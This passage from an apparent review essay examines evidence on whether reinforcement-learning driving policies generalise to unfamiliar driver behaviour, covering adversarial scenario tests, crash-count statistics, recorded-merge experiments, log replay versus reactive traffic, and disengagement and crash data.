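| CAT | 29.8% | 38.9% | 37% |
| Rule-based | 34.8% | below 33.4% | 33% |
| SAGE | 30.7% | 33.4% | 31% |

Training against CAT reduced crashes by 15.6 percentage points under CAT and by about 7 points under the other two attacks, so a little under half of the benefit carried over to them. The policy trained on rule-based attacks seems to have transferred better, but it also drove much more slowly. Under SAGE's attacks, it averaged 6.0 m/s and completed half the route, compared with 8.8 m/s and 62% for the policy trained without attacks. The SAGE-trained policy averaged 9.0 m/s and completed 69%, so caution doesn't explain its lower crash rate.

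An adversarial crash rate depends on the tester's settings as well as the policy. SAGE's attack on one learned policy succeeded 11% of the time at its most realistic setting and 28% at its most aggressive.

The benefits of adversarial training can extend to ordinary traffic. *LLM-attacker* (2025) reports that it led to roughly half as many crashes as training on recorded scenes alone, both in normal scenes and under attack. But the same attacks don't help every system. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained two driving systems, neither of which relies on reinforcement learning, on attacks not tailored to any particular system. One system's crash rate fell to 19.1%, while the other's stayed at 38.8%.

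This evidence is encouraging for Kamran's claim, but indirect. The attacks differ in how a car gets in the way, but all are designed to cause a crash. None of these tests includes a driver who wants to let the ego vehicle in and shows it in an unfamiliar way, so a policy could learn to survive every attack and still wait for drivers who are trying to help.

### How much a crash count can show

A crash-free test is weaker evidence than it looks. If a policy crashes with probability $p$ in each independent scenario, it gets through 30 of them without a crash with probability $(1-p)^{30}$. Setting this to 5% gives

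$$p=1-0.05^{1/30}\approx 0.095$$

so zero crashes in 30 scenarios, the number in Kamran's intersection study, still allow a crash rate of about 10% at 95% confidence. The case for safety there depends on the reasoning behind the safety layer, because the count adds little. It takes 299 crash-free scenarios to bring the limit down to 1%.

Comparing two policies takes more data still. If they crash at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ over $n$ episodes each, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

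$$p_2-p_1\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The crash rates of 1% and 2% in Kamran's merging study show how wide this interval can be.

| Episodes per policy | Crashes | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 and 2 | −2.4 to 4.4 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 10 and 20 | −0.06 to 2.06 percentage points |
| 2,300 | 23 and 46 | 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points |

If one policy crashes 10 times in 1,000 episodes and the other 20 times, the confidence interval for the difference in their crash rates just includes zero. An exact calculation gives weaker evidence of a difference. If the two policies were equally safe, 30 crashes would still split at least this unevenly about 10% of the time. With 100 episodes each, the comparison is nearly worthless, because one crash against two is the most even split possible for three crashes. An 80% chance of detecting a true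 difference between 1% and 2% requires about 2,300 episodes per policy.

These formulas assume independent episodes, and published results don't always fit that assumption. Wei and colleagues describe five training seeds (separate training runs with different random starting points) and 500 test episodes for each. At the smallest bound, PPO's average crash rate is 82.17%, with a spread of only 0.29 points between seeds. If the episodes were independent, chance alone should produce a spread of about 1.7 points. Perhaps each run faced the same traffic. The average also doesn't match 2,500 episodes, which can only produce multiples of 0.04%, but it would fit three runs of 200 episodes.

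Results also vary between training runs, and more test episodes can't remove that uncertainty. Without an attack, standard SAC policies crashed in 10.8% of turns in the study by Wei and colleagues and in none in the nearly identical set-up of Fan and colleagues, a difference larger than many published improvements.

Suppose that policies trained from different seeds have true crash rates averaging 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Testing five seeds for 1,000 episodes each estimates that average with a standard error of 0.49 points. Running 10,000 episodes per seed reduces the error only to 0.45 points, while testing ten seeds for 1,000 episodes each reduces it to 0.35.

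### A test that would settle the claim

A fair test of the abstract's claim would fix the generalist's training noise levels and driving styles in advance and hold out at least one whole style, not just a few parameter values from a familiar one.

Five styles would be enough to start with: drivers who yield by braking early, by braking late, by changing lanes, or by speeding up to leave room behind them, and non-cooperative drivers who slow briefly and then carry on. Each style should be held out in turn, since a single held-out style might happen to be easy.

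Noise and style need to vary both separately and together.

| | Noise level from training | New noise level |
|---|---|---|
| **Styles from training** | baseline | effect of noise alone |
| **Held-out style** | effect of style alone | combined effect |

Suppose new sensor noise raises the crash rate from 1% to 2%, and a new driving style raises it from 1% to 3%. If the two effects added up, the rate with both would be 4%. A rate of 8% would mean that noise makes an unfamiliar driver's behavior harder to interpret. The rate could also be below 4%, because noise can make a policy too uncertain to act on a misleading cue.

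The same tests should also be run on a policy trained on the held-out style, a fixed rule such as IDM, and a second generalist that is given the other drivers' true intentions. If the second generalist handles the new style and the first doesn't, the first is probably failing because it infers those intentions incorrectly.

Researchers should test every policy with and without the safety layer and report crashes, interventions and delay. They would have to say beforehand how much extra delay or risk counts as failure. They could then search for the worst drivers within each held-out style, as long as they keep the crashes from that search out of the averages.

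*RCG* (2025) already uses part of this layout. It trains driving agents with different scenario generators and compares them on seven types of test, using 200 held-out recorded scenes and four training seeds. Replacing its types of dangerous traffic with types of yielding would bring it close to a test of the claim.

Computing power is not an obstacle. Testing five held-out styles with ten seeds each requires 50 generalist policies. If each trains for about 300,000 steps, as Kamran's intersection policies did, the total is about 15 million steps. Training the comparison policies might multiply this several times, but the total would still be far below the 10¹¹ steps that Distelzweig and colleagues used to train one policy through self-play.

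## Recorded human driving and vehicles on the road

Nearly every driver in the tests so far was controlled by a formula or a trained network. People may yield in ways that no simulator designer thought of, so Kamran also trained and tested merging policies on recordings of real traffic in Germany and China. In his introduction, he describes a policy that learns to recognise cooperative drivers in one country and then makes poor decisions in another. To test that example with the recordings, he would have had to train policies on one country's drivers and test them on the other's.

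### Policies learned from recorded merges

Kamran split the recordings into separate merges, each following one car from when it is first in line on the slip road until it is 20 m past the conflict zone. He then used offline reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from a fixed set of recorded decisions without trying any actions itself. Each record contains the positions and speeds of the merging car and its nearest neighbours on the motorway, the acceleration the human driver chose, a reward, and the situation one frame later.

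An offline learner can easily overrate an action that no recorded driver took, because it never tries the action and corrects its estimate. Kamran therefore used batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which keeps the policy to actions resembling those in the recordings. The reward was 0.1 for completing the merge and −0.001 for every other frame. It included no penalty for crashing, and the recordings contained no crashes. The policy could learn safe driving only from people who had avoided dangerous situations, so the recordings are little help once it gets into one.

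He trained one policy with every driver's true intention, one without intentions, and one with the masked intentions from his simulator study. The table shows the share of merges recorded in China that each policy completed without a collision.

| Policy trained with | Tested with intentions | Tested without intentions |
|---|---|---|
| true intentions | 90% | – |
| no intentions | – | 75% |
| masked intentions | 85% | 80% |

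Even when given the true intentions, the offline policy failed in 10% of merges, while the simulated policies with the same information crashed in 1–2%. One possible reason is that real people are unpredictable. But the offline policy also could not practise and had no crash penalty, and the cars around it could not react, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the drivers.

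Kamran doesn't give the number of test merges, but all four success rates are multiples of 5%, so they could come from as few as 20 merges. With 20 independent merges per policy, the 95% interval for the 15-point advantage of knowing intentions would run from −8 to 38 points, and with 100, from 5 to 25. The masked policy's five-point advantage over the policy trained without intentions is much less certain. A test would need about 1,100 merges per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

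These results don't show whether a policy trained on one country's drivers works in the other. Kamran prepared training data from both countries but reports success rates only for China, and he doesn't state whether the tested policies had learned from German recordings, Chinese recordings or both. He also doesn't mention holding any merges out of training. If the policies had trained on the merges in the test, the drivers were not new to them. In the German abstract of his dissertation, Kamran says the offline policy copes with new driving styles, but he leaves this out of the corresponding sentence in the English abstract.

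The German and Chinese recordings contain a hint that driving styles differ between the two places. In the Chinese data, some drivers who ended up behind the merging car would have reached the conflict zone first at constant speed, so they must have slowed down to let it in. Kamran points this out only for China. A policy trained on German merges might not account for such a driver yielding. He could have checked this by training one policy on each country's recordings and testing both on merges from both countries that were left out of training.

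Kamran also did not connect the masked policy to an intention estimator, the component that was supposed to make transfer possible. The policy received either the true intention labels or none, and its 80% success rate was measured with none. An estimator that assigned high confidence to wrong labels for unfamiliar drivers could have produced a lower rate.

### A failed merge and a false label

In one merge recorded in China, a motorway driver ahead of the slip-road car did not intend to yield. The policy trained without drivers' intentions accelerated at 1.4 m/s² to get in front. It braked after 2.0 seconds but still hit the other car at 5.1 seconds. The policy given drivers' true intentions slowed from the start and merged behind the other car.

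The masked policy, without any labels, made the same initial mistake of trying to get in front. It started braking after 1.7 seconds, 0.3 seconds earlier than the policy that crashed, and merged safely behind the other car. Kamran sees this as a benefit of training with masked intentions. That may well be right, but one merge whose outcome depended on a fraction of a second is too little evidence to tell a better strategy from luck.

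In a different merge, Kamran deliberately gave the masked policy a false label that marked an uncooperative driver as cooperative. The policy accelerated to pass the driver, began to slow at 3.0 seconds, and crashed at 5.2 seconds. Training with masked labels had not prepared the policy for a false label.

Kamran then repeated the merge with the safety layer. The layer did not use the label and treated the driver as one who would not yield. It made the car brake hard from 2.9 seconds, and the car merged safely behind. The policy on its own had begun to slow the car only 0.1 seconds later, so the harder braking probably mattered more than the earlier start.

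With the layer in place, Kamran reports no collisions for any of the policies, though some merges involved uncomfortable emergency braking. Recorded traffic is a reasonable test of this layer because the layer assumes that nobody will make room. But if there were only 20 test merges, a crash-free result would still be consistent with a true crash rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence.

### Drivers who repeat the past

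Kamran tested his policies by log replay. A simulated car replaced the recorded merging car, and all the other cars repeated their recorded movements regardless of what it did. He concedes that this may not be the best way to evaluate a policy, and notes that a policy that copied the human driver would never crash.

Log replay can create crashes that a real driver would easily have prevented. Suppose the ego vehicle merges at 12 m/s, 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. In the recording, that driver had an empty lane and kept a constant speed, so the replayed car hits the ego vehicle four seconds later. A real driver who braked at only 1 m/s² would match the ego vehicle's speed within three seconds and still be 7.5 m behind. Kamran ignored collisions in which another car hit the ego vehicle before it reached the conflict zone but counted all collisions inside or beyond the zone, so this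 one would have counted as the policy's mistake.

Replay can also make a policy look better than it is. If the recorded driver slowed for the original merging car, the replayed car will slow at the same moment for any policy, even one that gives no sign that it is about to merge. The policy then gets credit for a gap that opened in response to the original car. Replay therefore can't test whether a policy can make a clear attempt to merge.

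The intention labels have a related weakness. Kamran labelled motorway drivers cooperative if they ended up behind the merging car and uncooperative if they ended up ahead, so a driver who was willing to yield was still labelled uncooperative if the merging driver waited. In replay, that driver's car goes first again, which matches the label. The policy with "true intentions" therefore knew the order in which the recorded cars had merged, which even an excellent estimator could not always have predicted. Its 15-point advantage may overstate the value of estimating drivers' intentions accurately.

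In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a collection of scenes in which replay fails. They replaced the recorded path of the ego vehicle with a different but drivable one and had everyone else repeat their recorded movements. At least one car collided with the ego vehicle in 83% of the 2,636 scenes, and the time to collision fell below half a second in 98%. These rates don't show how often replay gives wrong results for an ordinary policy, because Zhang and colleagues chose the paths to force a reaction from other drivers. They also checked by hand that the paths met their requirements, including that the other cars could avoid the conflict by driving reasonably. In 937 of the scenes, the ego vehicle kept roughly to its recorded route and changed mainly its speed, the only thing Kamran's merging policies could change.

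### The same policy in different traffic

Researchers can replace the replayed cars with reactive ones. The nuPlan benchmark, which contains about 1,300 hours of recorded driving, offers both options. Its reactive cars are the lane-following IDM cars that Gigaflow's policy faced. Pedestrians and cyclists do not react, because the designers considered them too uncooperative to model easily, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024).

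*CaRL* (2025) reports results in both kinds of traffic for a planner trained by reinforcement learning. Like a policy, the planner chooses where the ego vehicle goes next. Scores range from 0 to 100 and combine progress, comfort and safety. A run scores zero if the ego vehicle causes a crash or leaves the road.

| What drives the ego vehicle | Log replay | IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 91.3 | 90.6 |
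| Diffusion Planner (imitation of human driving) | 90 | 83 |
| Recorded human path | 93.5 | 80.3 |

The recorded human path is a useful control because the person drove well in the original traffic. The same path scores 13 points lower when IDM controls the other cars, so a large drop can come from a mismatch with the simulated traffic even when the driving was good. CaRL's planner lost less than one point. That would be good evidence against a general weakness of reinforcement learning if the planner had not practised among IDM cars.

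Traffic models learned from recordings should behave more like people. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into plausible paths step by step, to control the cars most likely to interact with the ego vehicle. The other cars replay the log. The next table shows scores on a set of difficult scenes and ranks among the study's eight planners. PDM-Hybrid is a version of the PDM planner with a learned component.

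| What drives the ego vehicle | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | 76.1 (1st) | 67.4 (3rd) |
| PDM | 75.2 (2nd) | 67.3 (4th) |
| Diffusion Planner | 68.8 (3rd) | 75.7 (1st) |
| IDM | 62.3 (4th) | 57.5 (5th) |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 60.3 (5th) | 73.4 (2nd) |
| Recorded human path | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The planners built on IDM lost their lead once the traffic stopped following IDM. Peng and colleagues conclude that such planners benefit from the simpler drivers in the original benchmark. The change was much smaller on a random selection of scenes, where PDM stayed first and lost only one point.

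The learned traffic may have its own bias, though, in favour of the imitation planners. The traffic model and those planners both learned from recorded human driving, so they may have picked up similar patterns of who goes first. The recorded human path scores highly, which suggests that the learned cars stay fairly close to what the recorded drivers did.

Peng and colleagues also ran the Diffusion Planner in all three kinds of traffic while measuring the realism of the other cars. The rate of collisions involving the ego vehicle was highest with the cautious IDM formula, at 2.3%, compared with 1.5% in both log replay and learned traffic. They attribute this to IDM cars reacting only to the car in front. At one junction they describe, an IDM car drives along the centre of its lane into the ego vehicle's path, where a person would have steered around the ego vehicle.

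Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) reached a partly different conclusion in *When Planners Meet Reality*. They tested 14 planners, including CaRL's, among cars controlled by SMART, a network that predicts movement in small steps, much as a language model predicts words. Nearly all the planners scored lower than in IDM traffic. Planners trained by imitation got worse in simple scenes, whereas the Diffusion Planner and PlanTF had improved in Peng and colleagues' random selection. Both studies found that rule-based planners do worse in difficult scenes when IDM traffic is replaced. Their disagreement about imitation suggests that a planner's score depends on which model of human driving controls the traffic.

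Planners trained in closed loop, where their actions affect what happens next, had the best and most stable results in SMART traffic. This counts in favour of reinforcement learning, which trains that way. But Hagedorn and colleagues also tested the planners on 30 lane-change scenarios, in light, medium and heavy traffic, that other researchers had made harder. All the learned planners deteriorated abruptly at some point, while the rule-based ones maintained reasonable basic driving.

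SMART traffic also leaves out much of the variety that matters for Kamran's claim. To make the simulation repeatable, Hagedorn and colleagues had each car always take its most likely next movement. If 90% of drivers hold their speed in some situation and 10% brake late to let someone in, every simulated driver in that situation holds their speed. The traffic may therefore be realistic on average but never include unusual ways of yielding.

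Results can also depend on how the simulated cars behave. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compares ego collisions when the other cars all replay the log, all react, or are split evenly between the two. Full reactivity improved on replay by more than 23% in the first second, but its overall advantage shrank when the system replanned every half second. The mixture was the most robust across replanning rates. The choice of scenes matters too. *Driving is a Game* (2025) presents a planner that predicts how other drivers will respond to its own plan. Its lead was modest on a set of generally difficult scenes, but it beat the next-best planner by nearly 30% on lane changes, where negotiation matters most.

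### A merging policy tested in three kinds of traffic

Most of these planners were not trained with reinforcement learning, and the benchmarks mix merges with many other situations. Lin, Xie and Liu (2024) studied a problem closer to Kamran's in *Autonomous vehicle decision and control through reinforcement learning with traffic flow randomization*. They trained merging policies in three kinds of simulated traffic and tested each policy in all three, with 1,000 merges per test.

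The plain traffic consisted of identical IDM drivers. In the randomised traffic, each driver had a different time gap, acceleration limit, top speed and eagerness to change lanes. The third kind came from LimSim, a simulator in which each car near the ego vehicle compares many possible paths every half second and takes the one that best balances smoothness, safety and speed. Their speeds and following distances resemble those in a set of motorway recordings.

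| Test traffic | Trained in plain traffic | Trained in LimSim traffic | Trained in randomised traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98.5% | 76.4% | 91.6% |
| LimSim | 95.2% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Randomised | 56.0% | 66.7% | 99.3% |

The table shows the share of merges without a collision. The specialists did badly among randomised drivers, as Kamran would expect. The generalist did well in LimSim traffic, which it had not been trained on. It scored 0.7 percentage points higher than the policy trained there, though that difference could easily be chance. It did worse among plain IDM drivers, crashing in more than 8% of merges, so simple traffic is evidently not always easy for a policy trained on other traffic.

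The generalist also earned the lowest average reward of the three policies in LimSim traffic, despite having the fewest crashes. The reward includes penalties for stopping, jerky driving, uneven gaps and making the car behind brake, so the generalist must have done worse on some of these. It may have avoided crashes partly by driving more hesitantly.

This result favours varied training, but it still doesn't involve human drivers. LimSim calculates its cars' paths, and traffic with realistic speeds and gaps can still lack drivers who yield as people do. The randomised traffic also varied within fairly narrow ranges, such as time gaps of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and top speeds of 7.3 to 9.3 m/s. Lin and colleagues list a test on a real vehicle as future work.

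### What disengagements can show

A disengagement occurs when the human supervisor takes over from the automated system. In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,843 disengagements from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. They rebuilt 100 cases in which a cyclist or pedestrian rushed across the road and 100 in which a car overtook the robotaxi and cut in sharply. nuPlan's reactive mode would not have covered the cyclist and pedestrian cases well, because its cyclists and pedestrians only repeat recorded movements.

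Their method searches for the moment when another road user first did something unfamiliar. A network learns how people and cars moved during the policy's training. For each road user in the recording, it generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead. If the actual position has a probability below 0.01%, the method treats that moment as the point when the cause of the disengagement began. If it finds no such moment, it attributes the supervisor's takeover to something else and does not change the policy.

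The policy then trains on the case in simulation. In some episodes, the other road user repeats the unfamiliar behaviour before reacting to the ego vehicle. In others, it reacts from the start, so that the policy doesn't learn to expect danger every time. Zhou and colleagues trained on less than 5% of the cases of each type and tested on all the cases.

| Further training | Person rushing across: crashed / stuck | Car cutting in: crashed / stuck |
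|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings only | 45% / 0% | 42% / 0% |
| Reactive traffic, starting from a random moment | 12% / 39% | 35% / 15% |
| Reactive traffic, starting from the detected moment | 0% / 18% | 6% / 13% |

A policy trained against vehicles replaying fixed paths still crashed in over 40% of cases, many of them very similar to those it had trained on. The full method nearly eliminated the crashes, but the ego vehicle still got stuck in 13–18% of cases. Further training on a handful of examples can evidently fix a specific weakness, while making the policy somewhat more hesitant.

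The study is only indirect evidence about deployed vehicles. Its situations came from real roads, but the policy that improved was not the one in the robotaxis. Zhou and colleagues had trained it in the CARLA simulator, among randomly placed cars and pedestrians, and the tests also took place there.

The study also can't show how often unfamiliar behaviour causes disengagements, because its method assumes this cause. Zhou and colleagues don't report what share of the 2,843 events involved behaviour that the detector would flag. The detector also makes mistakes, and it flagged 7.5% of frames from normal driving until they limited it to road users within 20 m. Like other detectors of unfamiliar inputs, it would miss a driver who slows in an ordinary way without intending to yield, so the method would attribute a resulting disengagement to another cause.

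### Crash reports and new cities

Official crash data and company safety reports cover far more driving than any of these experiments, and robotaxi services meet new drivers when they expand to new cities. These records can show how safe a service is, but they are much less useful for telling whether a learned policy misread an unfamiliar driving style.

If a robotaxi brakes for a car in the next lane and is hit from behind, the policy may have misjudged what the driver in the next lane intended to do. Alternatively, the sensors may have reported a movement that never happened, a safety layer may have overruled a good decision, or the driver behind may have been looking at a phone. A crash report that describes the vehicles, the place and the damage would look much the same in each case. It may also be unclear whether a learned policy chose the action, since a deployed system can combine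 learned components with hand-written rules.

A policy that can't predict what local drivers will do may still stay safe by waiting for a large gap, but this slows the journey or annoys the driver behind. A low crash rate can hide this problem, as it did in Kamran's intersection study.

Moving to a new city changes the roads, weather, traffic density and signs as well as the drivers. A company may also drive there with human supervisors before it opens the service and use the recordings to update its software, so the local driving style is no longer unseen when passengers first ride. A good safety record would then show good preparation rather than zero-shot transfer.

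The distances required are another obstacle. Zhou and colleagues cite an average of 47,000 km per disengagement in the United States. If the true disengagement rate doubled when a fleet with that average moved to a new city, the company would need to drive about 1.1 million km in each city to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. That distance would produce around 23 disengagements in the old city and 45 in the new one. The company would also have to leave the software unchanged throughout, and still work out which of the extra disengagements were related to driving style.

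A company could isolate the cause more directly by running a frozen copy of its old policy in the background while a person or a newer system drives in the new city. At every merge, the copy would record the action it would have taken and its estimate of each driver's intention, if it makes one. Engineers could compare these records with what the drivers did next, and with similar merges in the old city. The comparison would reveal the policy's misjudgments before they led to a crash. It would not show how other drivers would have responded to the old policy's actions, because the copy never controls the car.
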